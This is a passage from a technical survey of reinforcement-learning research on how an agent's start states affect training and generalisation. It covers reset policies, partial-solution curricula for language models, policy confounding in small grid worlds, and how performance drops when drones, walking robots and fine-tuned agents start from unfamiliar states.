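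Physical robots have no reset command, so Sharma and colleagues train a second policy that brings the robot back to states resembling those in 10 to 30 demonstrations. The main policy then tries the task again. In a simulated peg-insertion task, the final policy scored an average of 0.40 out of 1 over five runs, while the other methods without regular resets scored zero and an agent with ordinary resets scored 1. On the mug task, their method scored 0.98 and the agent with ordinary resets scored 0.80, so starting from varied states can produce a better policy than reliably returning to the usual one.

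Starting episodes from demonstrations can bias an agent towards the states the demonstrator visited. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that in games with hidden information, such starts can also change the game's solution. A card player infers an opponent's hand from how the opponent has played so far. If training episodes begin in the middle of recorded human games, each possible hidden hand occurs as often as it did under human play, so the agent may learn wrong beliefs about what its actual opponent holds. The paper proposes training on the original and altered games together, as separate tasks.

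### Partial solutions as start states

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its state is the question plus everything written so far. Ordinary training starts every attempt from the question alone, which is a fixed start. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it earns a reward with probability p^n, as in the corridor.

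Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, start attempts partway through a reference solution. For each question, their method, AdaBack, keeps a range for the share of the solution to reveal, initially from none to all. It draws a share from this range, and the model completes the answer several times. If the average reward is below a threshold, the next draw reveals more, and otherwise it reveals less. Occasionally the model gets only the question, because that is all it will get in tests.

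The first test of AdaBack used an artificial task with 16 steps. At each step the model writes one bit of its choice and one check bit that depends on the input, the chosen bit and the previous check bit. Random guessing gets all 16 check bits right once in 65,536 attempts on average. After supervised training on 1,024 examples, a one-billion-parameter model learned the task with AdaBack in fewer than 700 iterations. Training from the question alone earned only the small reward for correct formatting. R3, an earlier method that mixes partial solutions of all lengths and so resembles choosing start states uniformly at random, reached a reward of 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

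The differences were much smaller on real mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions solved by models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. GSM8k has the easiest problems and DeepScaleR the hardest.

| Benchmark, model size | Bare question | Bare question, after supervised training on the solutions | Mixed partial solutions (R3) | AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, 1B | 7.9 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
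| GSM8k, 3B | 63.7 | 72.7 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
| MATH, 1B | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| MATH, 3B | 15.0 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| DeepScaleR, 1B | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepScaleR, 3B | 6.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

The second column of scores is the fairer baseline, since those models also learned from the reference solutions. Mixed starts beat it in five of the six rows, mostly by a point or two. AdaBack clearly beat mixed starts only on DeepScaleR and for the smaller model on MATH. Amani and colleagues consider AdaBack's deficit on GSM8k small compared with the normal variation between training runs, and its narrower wins may also be due to that variation. They found no benefit for models that could already solve nearly all the training questions within a few hundred iterations.

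Three papers from 2026 continue in this direction. *RPO* trains models to complete partial reasoning and reports up to 92.6% faster training, largely because the model has less text to generate. *IRIS* starts the model from nearly finished solutions and moves back in fixed stages to the question alone. *Depth Before Breadth* first trains language-model agents from starting points that move backwards along successful examples. It then starts them from points in their own attempts, which takes them into situations the examples don't contain.

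### When a uniform draw is enough

On a small grid, choosing start states carefully can do little better than drawing them uniformly. In the 21-cell grid, an agent that moves at random reaches the goal before a hazard in about 17% of episodes with uniform starts, against 6% from the corner. From 11 of the 21 cells, its chance of success is already in the 10% to 90% range that Florensa and colleagues look for in a start state. This is consistent with Jordan and his co-authors' four-rooms results, in which restarting in rarely visited states worked about as well as restarting uniformly.

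Uniform starts fail when most states are far from any reward, as they were for the robot arm with the key. A programmer can check for this before training by running the untrained agent from a few hundred random states and counting how often it succeeds. If it almost never does, switching from a fixed start to a uniform one probably won't help much, and starting near the goal or along a demonstration makes more sense. If it succeeds fairly often, a reasonable default is to use uniform starts and mix in some episodes from the deployment start. For exploration, a single fixed start is adequate when the agent can already find the reward from there.

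## Why does an agent trained from one start fail from another?

An agent that reliably finds the reward from its usual start may fail when an evaluator places it elsewhere in the same environment. One possible cause is that the agent has too little data from around the new start to learn what to do there, which can happen even if it stores every value separately in a table. The other is that a neural network can learn a shortcut, a rule that gives the right action only along the agent's usual route. Longer training from the usual start does little to supply the missing data, and it can make a shortcut worse.

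### Missing data in a 5 × 5 grid

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of missing data by giving their agents tables instead of neural networks. They trained the agents from start state S and tested them from start state T, with the same goal G.

```
S    .    .    .    G
.    .    .    .    .
.    .    .    .    .
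.    .    .    .    .
T    .    .    .    .
```

In (column, row) coordinates counted from the top left, S is at (0,0), G is at (4,0) and T is at (0,4). (An appendix lists the test start as (4,0), apparently with the row first.) The agent moves as in the 21-cell grid, but this grid has no hazards. The reward is 2 for reaching G, which ends the episode, and −0.04 for any other step. Episodes that don't reach G stop after 250 steps. The agents learned with γ = 0.9, but Jiang and his co-authors scored them on undiscounted return.

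The best route from S takes four moves and returns 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. The best route from T takes eight moves and returns 1.72. In testing, the agents always took the action they rated highest, so an agent that revisited a cell repeated the same loop until the time limit and scored −10. Few test returns therefore fall between −10 and the return of a successful route. If one trained agent in ten loops and the others take the best route from T, the average test return falls from 1.72 to about 0.55.

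The experiment compared three ways of learning:

- Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest value in the table.
- Q-learning with UCB (upper confidence bound) exploration takes the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a)), where t is the number of steps so far and N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that state.
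- A policy gradient method adjusts a table of action preferences, with a bonus of strength β for keeping its choices random.

Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of ε, c and β, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each. All three methods soon reached the best return from S. From T, UCB found the best route in almost every run, so its test return was about 1.72. The policy gradient came second, and ε-greedy had the lowest average and the widest spread. The paper shows the results for these two only as curves, so their order is clearer than the size of the gap between them.

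These results are for the settings with the best test returns (ε = 0.9, c = 45 and β = 0.1). A developer who could test only from S could not have picked them, since every method looked perfect from there. Choosing settings by test return makes all three methods look better than they are, but ε-greedy still did badly.

The table goes wrong near T during early exploration. Suppose all entries start at zero. When the agent first wanders through the bottom left of the grid, each move earns a reward of −0.04 and leads to a cell whose entries are also zero, so with the initial step size of 0.05 that move's entry drops to −0.002. The highest entry in such a cell then belongs to whichever move the agent has tried least, which might well be into the wall. Values spreading back from the goal would correct this error, but an agent that has found the top row has little reason to return, so its entries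 near T stay roughly as they were.

### Exploration in place of random starts

With c = 45, the UCB bonus is large enough to keep the agent moving over the whole board. If all 1,000 episodes ran to the time limit, the agent would take 250,000 steps, or about 2,600 for each of the 96 state-action pairs. The bonus would still be about 3.1, more than the reward for reaching the goal. The agent therefore keeps trying all four moves in every cell at similar rates until training ends. This doesn't distort the learned Q-values, because Q-learning's updates assume the best next move, whatever the agent actually does.

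A uniform reset would bring in the same data by putting the agent near T directly. Jiang and colleagues connect the two through a known bound for Q-learning. To bring every entry within δ of its correct value, the agent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to

1 / (d_min (1 − γ)⁵ δ²) + t_mix / (d_min (1 − γ)).

d_min is the share of time the agent spends on its rarest state-action pair, and t_mix is how long the agent's position takes to stop depending on where it started. Both terms contain 1/d_min, so if the agent visits its rarest pair ten times as often, it needs about a tenth of the steps, provided t_mix stays the same. The bound doesn't depend on whether a reset or the agent's own moves produced those visits. But it assumes one long run without episodes, so it is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting training times.

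The same reasoning explains why the agents did so well from S. The pairs that an agent visits often include the best route along the top row. Even the rarest of these pairs comes up far more often than the rarest pair on the whole board, so their values settle much sooner.

Oddly, ε-greedy failed even with ε = 0.9, when nine moves in ten were random and the agent must have wandered a good deal. Jiang and colleagues suspect one-step updates are part of the reason. Q-learning moves information back from the goal by one cell per update, and T is eight cells away. The policy gradient learns from whole episodes, so one good episode affects every state it passed through. To check this, they ran Sarsa(λ), which also learns from whole trajectories, with ε-greedy exploration. It beat both ε-greedy Q-learning and the policy gradient but was less reliable than UCB.

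The shrinking step size probably matters too. It falls as 0.05/√t, so by step 10,000 an update corrects only 0.05% of an entry's error. Useful information that reaches a cell late hardly changes its value. The UCB agent used the same step sizes but tried neglected actions from the beginning, when updates were still large.

An agent can also leave its usual route even when its starting point stays the same. In a second experiment, on a 7 × 7 grid, the agent started in the same cell in training and testing, but in testing a gust of wind had a 40% chance of pushing it two cells sideways. The methods performed much as before relative to each other.

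Exploration can replace random starts only where the agent can reach the other states without too much difficulty. A 5 × 5 grid without hazards is about the easiest case. In the ten-step corridor, where one mistake ends the episode, an agent that always started at the far end learned far more slowly than one with random starts. Jiang and colleagues call their grid a toy example and use it to motivate an exploration method for games with unseen layouts, which is a harder problem.

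### Policy confounding

Unlike a table, a neural network uses the same weights for all states, and it can learn a simpler representation by ignoring any input that makes no difference to its predictions. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that the agent's own behaviour can make an important input look useless, which they call policy confounding.

Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the network actually uses. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

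R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward to expect after action a, given Φ(s), among the states that π visits. On the right, the "do" operator, which comes from research on causation, stands for setting Φ(s) by hand. We then have to consider every state that shares those features, including states π would never reach. If the two sides differ, the network's prediction is correct only while the agent keeps to its usual behaviour.

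Suau and colleagues prove that a network never needs more inputs for the states a policy visits than for all states, and sometimes needs fewer. Whenever it needs fewer, the policy has confounded the representation. This can happen even with an optimal policy, which may increase the risk because it tends to keep the agent on a few efficient routes.

One of their examples depends directly on a fixed start. If the agent always begins in the same cell and makes the same moves, the number of steps taken determines its position. The network can then choose moves from the step count alone, without using the agent's position. In the 21-cell grid used earlier, such an agent would move right four times and then up four times, which is perfect from the corner. From (1,3), its second move would take it into the hazard at (3,3).

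### The key and the door

Key2Door is a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent has to collect the key and then open the door. Its current observation gives its location but not whether it has the key, so it also receives a record of past observations. In training, every episode starts in the first cell. An agent that follows the best route always has the key by the time it reaches the third cell. From there on, it can ignore the record and treat its location as proof that it has the key.

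For the test, the experimenters start the agent in the second-to-last cell without the key. An agent that uses only its location walks to the door and can't open it. An agent that uses its record can tell that it hasn't been to the key, and goes to get it.

Two other small environments create the same problem. In the Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. The agent learns to take one path after green and another after purple, so its location soon reveals the signal. In the test, ice in the middle of the maze pushes it from one path to the other. Diversion shows that the failure doesn't require hidden information. The agent can always observe its column and row, but during training it only travels along the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces it onto the bottom row.

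Suau and colleagues trained ten agents with PPO and ten with DQN in each environment and tested them at intervals during training. With PPO, the test return at first rose along with the training return, then fell as the agents settled on one route, while the training return stayed high. The PPO agents had learned something that worked off their usual route and then lost it. Missing data alone would not cause this loss, because entries in a table stop changing for states that the agent no longer visits, so the agent can't get worse there.

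The researchers tested what the networks had lost by switching the signal in the T-Maze agent's record from green to purple and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference near the goals, where the agent has to choose between them. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start, where the agent picks its path.

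Developers should test earlier saved versions of an agent from other starts, as well as the final version. If an earlier version does better, the agent has probably lost an ability during training, and more episodes from the training start are unlikely to restore it.

### Old data and random actions

DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, performed optimally in both the training and test versions long after it had settled on a route. It trains on examples drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The buffer still contained episodes from earlier policies, in which the agent had wandered and location poorly predicted the key or the signal. PPO, by contrast, updates its policy only on data from its latest behaviour.

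In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN's test return declined with a buffer of 10,000 experiences but not with one of 100,000. A full buffer discards its oldest experiences first, so the smaller one soon held little besides the route the agent had settled on. By this reasoning, even a large buffer only delays the decline if training goes on long enough without exploration. Smaller buffers also affected the results in the other two environments.

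Random actions can keep the data varied instead. DQN normally stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. When it continued to act at random 10% of the time, it could cope with the ice in the T-Maze even with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time prevented the fall in test return in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but it was not enough in Key2Door.

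Figures from a later version of Key2Door, in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why. The corridor has seven locations, numbered 0 to 6, and the agent has two actions. It can see whether it has the key, and it trains from location 2 and is tested from location 6. If 20% of its actions are random, an agent that otherwise makes the best move will make it 90% of the time, since half of the random moves are also right. It is at location 6 without the key in fewer than one visit in a thousand, because getting there takes a long run of mistakes in the same direction. In the T-Maze, by contrast, a few random moves can put the agent on the other path.

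A random start would solve this problem much more easily. If the reset chose among the seven locations with equal probability and never supplied the key, one episode in seven would begin at location 6 without the key. Neither paper tests this prediction, though it follows from how the task works. Random starts alone would not fix every case. In the T-Maze, the signal appears only in the first cell, so an agent placed halfway along could not know which goal was correct unless the reset also provided a record that includes the signal.

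### Giving rare mistakes more weight

*Breaking Habits* tries to solve the problem by changing the learning rule instead of the data. Policy gradient methods weight each change to an action's probability by either the action's value, Q, or its advantage, Q − V. The choice makes no difference with exact gradients, but it can matter in practice because the agent learns from small batches, and a batch may contain only states in which the agent has the key.

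Suau shows that when the network can't distinguish certain states, the advantage is

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state and action occur among all the cases that the network represents in the same way, and Q̃ is the average value of the other cases. A very common case therefore gets a weight close to zero, and a rare one keeps nearly its full weight.

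He works this out for an agent at location 6 whose network uses only the location. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, however often the agent has the key. The advantages change as the policy improves:

| Chance of taking the best move | Share of visits without the key | Advantage of moving right, with the key | Advantage of moving right, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
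| 0.5 | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An agent that learns from Q-values keeps reinforcing "move right" at full strength every time it arrives with the key, even long after it has learned to make that move. When it moves right without the key, the Q-value that weights the update is zero, so it learns nothing from the mistake. If it learns from advantages instead, routine successes almost stop changing the network, while the rare failure strongly reduces the probability of moving right.

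In tests with PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy gradient method, agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three environments, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

PPO already used advantages in the 2023 experiments, where it failed. Suau attributes the failure to a step in most PPO implementations that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size before the update. When nearly all the advantages are close to zero, rescaling makes them large again, which cancels the benefit of using them. He tested this by switching the rescaling on and off. In Key2Door, agents trained with rescaling failed from the test start, which supports his explanation.

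It is less clear whether the reweighting itself keeps the network using the signal. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages also kept using many different routes, whereas the Q-value agents settled on one path for each colour. The advantage-trained agents therefore had more varied data, which could account for part of the improvement. Reweighting also cannot help with a case that never occurs in training. When the agent has a 90% chance of making the best move, it is almost never at location 6 without the key, so it has few mistakes to learn from.

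Neither paper establishes how far its results extend. Suau and colleagues built their environments as teaching examples, leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic settings, and say they have no complete remedy. The 2025 paper uses the same three environments, which its author helped design to bring out the problem. He draws no conclusion about more complex tasks and says that using advantages doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on the right inputs.

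### Racing drones that memorise a trajectory

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied drone racing, a far more demanding task, in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*. Policies that each trained on a single racetrack flew that track very fast, but none succeeded on a set of 40 unseen tracks, whereas a policy trained on many tracks succeeded in 69.8% of attempts. Green and colleagues conclude that single-track policies in effect memorise one trajectory.

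Two tests in simulation support this. The first added a gate to a figure-of-eight track, exactly on the path that the trained policy already flew. The drone only had to carry on as before, but after passing through the new gate it became unstable and crashed. The second test moved a policy to a new track. The first turn on its training track had been to the right, and on the new track the policy turned right at the first gate and crashed.

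The drone receives its speed, its orientation, its previous action and the relative positions of the next two gates, so it had the information it needed for the turn. The crash looks like the Key2Door failure, in which the agent stops using an input that its routine makes unnecessary. But the new gate also gave the network combinations of inputs it had never received in training, so a lack of training data could also explain the crash. Green and colleagues did not test which inputs the policies ignored, and both causes may have contributed.

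A further experiment shows how quickly a network can lose a skill once training on it stops. The researchers trained one policy on four tracks in turn, for 125 million steps each. Every time training moved to a new track, success on the earlier ones fell to zero and never recovered. The PPO agents in the small grids lost their ability off the usual route in a similar way, although their environment stayed the same and only their own behaviour narrowed.

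All of these tests change the gates or the track, so they are only indirect evidence about start states. The evaluation also varied the drone's starting position, but by no more than 0.8 metres in any direction. It is still unknown how a policy trained on a single track would perform if it started halfway round that track.

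## How much does performance drop when the start changes?

In several studies that changed only the start state, the loss in performance ranged from a few per cent to almost the whole score. Part of the loss may occur simply because the new start is harder. To measure how much comes from training at the original start, we need to estimate how well a policy could do from the new one, for example by training a second policy there.

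### Walking robots in unfamiliar poses

Reda and colleagues made this comparison for four simulated robots. They trained the policies with TD3, a policy gradient method that uses a replay buffer, and averaged each result over 10 runs. The width κ sets the range of starting poses, from a single pose at κ = 0 to any pose within the joint limits at κ = 1. At each test width, they compared a policy trained at κ = 0 with one trained at that width. The robot's body, the physics and the reward stayed the same. The table gives average returns for some of the widths they tried.

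| Robot | κ in the wide test | Narrow training, narrow test | Wide training, wide test | Narrow training, wide test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1 | 3,422 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,808 | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.3 | 2,300 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 0.3 | 2,459 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 1 | 2,459 | 585 | 10 |

The clearest case is Walker2D at κ = 0.3. The policy trained on these starts scored only 4% below the narrow benchmark, so the poses were not much harder, but the narrowly trained policy lost 74%. At κ = 1, the narrowly trained policy lost nearly everything, but even the policy trained on those starts scored 76% below the benchmark, so much of that drop reflects the difficulty of the poses.

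HalfCheetah is the exception, since agents trained on a narrow range of starts did slightly better even when tested on a wide range. Reda and colleagues point out that Ant and HalfCheetah are stable once they have dropped to the ground, so many different starts soon lead to similar states. This may explain the HalfCheetah result, but Ant still lost about half its return. The table does not show how much results varied between runs, so the small difference for HalfCheetah may also be noise.

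Agents with narrow starts usually learned faster and reached a higher final return in training. This is the opposite of the ten-step corridor, probably because walking tasks reward progress throughout the episode, so the agent doesn't have to search for its first reward. Reda and colleagues suggest that a narrow range lets the agent concentrate on a few situations, while a wide one gives it experience from very different parts of the state space. However, they scored each policy during training from its own range of starts, so the gap in return also reflects the extra difficulty of wide starts.

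### How many training starts are enough?

An agent can also train from a limited number of start states, rather than a single fixed start or fully random ones. A simulator's random seed is a number that determines its random choices, including the start state, so an agent trained on one seed always begins in the same state. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of starts by training agents on between 1 and 100 seeds. They tested the agents on 100 seeds and averaged the results over five runs.

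In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, agents trained from few starts did worse in tests than in training. About 10 starts were enough to close the gap. In Cartpole, there was no gap when the agent received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but a clear one when it received images instead.

Two robot-arm tasks are harder to interpret because each seed also changed the goal's position. In Reacher, the arm has to touch a point, and agents did about as well in tests as in training. In Thrower, the arm has to throw a ball into a box, and agents needed at least five training seeds to cope with new box positions. Zhang and colleagues then widened Thrower's start distribution by multiplying the start state by a factor m. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

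| Training seeds | m = 1 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Increasing the number of training seeds from one to five raised the return by 48 points, far more than even the widest starts lowered it. But more seeds did not make the agent less sensitive to starts far outside the training range. At m = 100, the loss was about 9 points with either one training seed or a hundred.

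The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues put five boxes in Thrower and told the agent which one to aim for, even 100 seeds left a gap between training and test scores. With one seed, the test score rose a little and then fell as training continued, as it later did for the PPO agents in Key2Door.

To check for memorisation, the experimenters divided Cartpole's states into three bands by the angle of the pole and multiplied the reward in some or all of the bands by a random number that differed between starts. An agent with a single start learned these arbitrary rewards. With 100 starts, the network didn't have the capacity to memorise them all, so it learned the real task instead, except when the reward was altered in every band.

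More training situations don't help much if the network cannot relate them to one another. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, Charniak (2020) trained agents in an empty 7 × 7 grid, including the outer walls. The agents trained on 1 to 16 instances, each a pair of start and goal cells, and then played 10 test games with goals in cells that had never been goals in training. Charniak repeated this 20 times for each setting. The table gives the percentage of test games in which the agent reached the goal within 100 moves.

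| Training instances | Q-learning | REINFORCE | REINFORCE, agent-centred view | Agent-centred view and built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 18 | 35 | 89 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 62 | 91 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 88 | 97 |
| 8 | 7 | 24 | 93 | 100 |
| 16 | 5 | 28 | 90 | 100 |

An agent that moved at random would reach the goal in roughly 80% of these games, so the agents in the first two columns did far worse than chance. Charniak attributes this to the network's input, which hardly changes when the goal moves because only a few of the 49 cells are different. The agent therefore tends to head for a goal location it learned in training. A Q-learning agent that always takes its highest-rated action can also get stuck in a loop, as in the previous section's 5 × 5 grid. REINFORCE chooses actions at random according to learned probabilities, which sometimes gets it out of the loop.

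The agent-centred view shifts the map so that the agent is always in the middle. A wall to its left then looks the same wherever it stands, and what it learns in one cell carries over to others. Built-in symmetry uses the same weights for situations that are rotations or mirror images of each other. With both, an agent trained on one instance performed better than the original REINFORCE agent trained on 16.

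Every test changed the goal, so the table can't show how much performance an agent would lose from a new start alone. It does show that agents trained on the same small set of situations can fail or succeed almost completely, depending on how the network represents those situations.

### Taking over in the middle of an episode

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sorted test states by whether the agent could have encountered them. On-policy states are those the trained agent visits from its training start. Off-policy states are those it could reach from that start by behaving differently. Unreachable states are valid under the environment's rules, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the training start.

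The researchers tested this on their own version of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of tracks, earns points for each new segment and must avoid five enemies. The agents learned from screen images with an improved version of DQN and always started from the same position. The researchers created off-policy states by letting a person or another trained agent play first, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. They created unreachable states by editing the board before the game began.

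One of these edits moved the player to a random tile, away from the enemies. It is the only test that changes just the player's starting position. The other edits removed enemies, shifted an enemy, added a segment of track or marked some segments as already complete.

The agent did worst when the player started in a different position and when some segments were already complete. It mostly stood still and often lost the game without completing a segment. Yet an agent trained from random positions earned 90% as much reward as the standard agent did from its usual start, so the new positions were not much harder.

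Taking 50 random actions at the start of each training episode nearly doubled the agent's reward, both from human starts and on all the edited boards, but longer training slightly reduced how well it handled the edits. Both results fit later work on policy confounding.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, started agents only from states that other agents had reached, which makes it easier to tell whether success was possible. They trained 10 agents with each of several algorithms on four simulated robots. One agent ran first, and another took over partway through. For each first runner, they recorded 200 episodes, kept the 100 with the highest returns and took five states from each. The second agent counted as failing if the robot fell or the simulator ended the episode for another reason.

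The first runner could nearly always carry on from these states. The table compares its failure rate with that of other agents trained by the same algorithm. SAC is similar to TD3 but also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

| Robot | SAC, first runner | SAC, takeover | TD3, first runner | TD3, takeover | PPO, first runner | PPO, takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 60.5% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
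| Walker2d | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.3% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.5% | 19.8% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

These failures are hard to attribute to the start states, since another agent had just shown that it could continue from them. The robot and the task were also unchanged. Lan and colleagues watched the SAC agents run and found that each usually held its upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that takes over has to change to its own posture without losing balance, which is much easier for the four-legged Ant than for the two-legged Humanoid.

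Individual agents varied widely around these averages. For SAC on Humanoid, the average was 38.0% and the standard deviation was 33.9 percentage points, so a test of one or two agents could have given a result far from the average.

Lan and colleagues then used other agents' states as training starts for SAC. On Humanoid, states from eight other agents cut the failure rate from 38.0% to 11.4%, but states from only one raised it to 55.7%. Extra starts can therefore be worse than none if they all come from one narrow source. Lan and colleagues suspect that the SAC agent overfitted to the single agent that supplied the states.

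Self-trajectory augmentation, a method that needs fewer resources, restarts the agent from states it handled well earlier in training but now rates poorly. This reduced the failure rate to 5.8%, compared with 19.7% when restart states were chosen without using the agent's ratings. The agent's return from the usual start was 5,899, compared with 5,650 for ordinary SAC. Training from more varied starts therefore need not make an agent worse at the original task, although it often made the training problem harder in Reda and colleagues' experiments.

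The method relies on the agent's value estimates being lower in unfamiliar states. For SAC on Humanoid, these estimates averaged 590 in the agent's own states, 305 in other SAC agents' states from which it succeeded, and 103 in those from which it failed. In Amidar, the DQN agent always overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states. An estimate can be too high and still be lower than usual, so a sharp fall may be a useful warning.

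### When one training start is enough

Some agents do well from new starts after training from only one. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, worked out when this happens in a problem simple enough for exact results. The state x is a list of D numbers, and at each step it changes to

x′ = Ax + Bu, with u = Kx.

The matrix A describes what the system does by itself, u is the control signal, and B describes the effect of u. The agent learns the matrix K by policy gradient, starting from K = 0, to minimise the sum of the squared lengths of the states over H steps. It should therefore bring the state to zero as quickly as possible. In the version that Razin and colleagues study, control carries no penalty and can push the state in any direction, so the ideal K makes A + BK equal to zero, which brings any state to zero in one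 step.

If the training starts don't span all D directions, infinitely many choices of K achieve the lowest training cost. They agree on the training starts and can differ arbitrarily elsewhere, like the 67 million tied policies in the 21-cell grid. Which one the agent learns depends on the states it passes through during training.

Suppose the state has two numbers, the only training start is (1, 0), and A and B are both the identity matrix. Every state in training then lies along the first direction, so the gradient never changes the part of K that responds to the second. The trained agent performs perfectly from (1, 0), but from (0, 1) it does nothing, and the state stays there for all H steps.

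Now suppose that A moves the state from the first direction to the second, then to the third, and so on in a cycle. An untrained agent visits every direction from a single start, and the gradient improves its response to each. Razin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, its excess cost from unseen directions is at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

times that of a controller that ignores those directions. With five directions and 20 steps, this is about 10%. With 100 steps, it is 0.6%.

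The useful experience comes from early training, before the agent has learned to cancel the state immediately. After that, an episode from the training start no longer reaches the other directions. The agent has one training start and the same learning rule in both systems, but the second system's own dynamics move the state into directions the agent would otherwise have to explore.

For a system with randomly chosen A, Razin and colleagues prove that one gradient step improves the response to unseen directions on average. But with five directions and two steps, the guaranteed improvement is only about 0.01%, even at the largest step size the theorem allows, and it shrinks extremely fast as H grows. Experiments suggest that the real effect is less limited, and that the link between exploration and performance from new starts also appears in non-linear systems with neural networks.

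### Fine-tuned agents in other rooms

Many recent agents are first trained on demonstrations and then trained further with reinforcement learning, which is called fine-tuning. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) tested whether fine-tuning makes these agents more dependent on their usual start. The tests used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the red ball", and Four Rooms, a related navigation task.

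For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the agents on 50 fixed combinations of layout and mission. They first tested the agents from the original starts, with 100 attempts per combination and three training runs. For the second test, they needed to know which rooms the pretrained policy could reach, so they ran it 100 times with more random action choices. They then placed each agent at 10 random positions in each of those rooms. The layout and mission stayed the same, so this test isolates the effect of the agent's start.

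The table gives the success rate from the original starts, followed by the rate from the new ones.

| Task | Pretrained policy | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2% → 30.2% | 73.0% → 41.3% | 46.2% → 21.1% | 80.2% → 60.6% |
| Pickup | 21.4% → 15.2% | 39.8% → 22.0% | 33.4% → 12.5% | 63.2% → 33.4% |
| Synthseq | 20.2% → 20.0% | 45.4% → 19.3% | 32.2% → 16.6% | 47.0% → 30.6% |
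| Bosslevel | 20.6% → 23.8% | 33.4% → 22.5% | 38.8% → 26.6% | 45.2% → 34.3% |
| Four Rooms | 70.4% → 65.0% | 89.6% → 82.7% | 89.2% → 15.3% | 92.4% → 88.7% |

The pretrained policy performed only slightly worse from the new starts, which suggests that they were not much harder overall. PPO improved on this policy from the original starts in all five tasks, but performed worse than it from the new starts in four. In Four Rooms, an evaluator who tested only the original starts would have ranked PPO and REINFORCE as practically equal.

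Polychromic PPO had the highest success rate from the new starts in all five tasks. It scores attempts in groups of four, multiplying their average reward by a measure of how much they differ, which in these tasks means how many visit different sets of rooms. An agent that always takes the same route therefore scores poorly even if it always succeeds. The method also resets the agent to states partway through its own episodes for further attempts. This comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the varied routes, the extra starts or both.

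PPO still performed poorly from the new starts in Four Rooms when it was given a bonus for rarely tried actions, with a success rate of 14.2%. The bonus had a fixed upper limit and shrank as the agent repeated an action, so the agent could still settle on a few routes, whereas the UCB bonus in the previous section's 5 × 5 grid was large enough to keep the agent exploring.

### Why the losses differ so much

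How much performance drops depends partly on how far the start moves. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) tested robot hands on real scissors and screwdrivers, moving each object by up to 5 cm along each horizontal axis and turning it by up to 30 degrees. The hands succeeded in 8 to 10 out of 10 attempts on each of three tasks, about as well as from the demonstrated positions. The shift was small, and the researchers had also varied the training data to prepare the policies for it.

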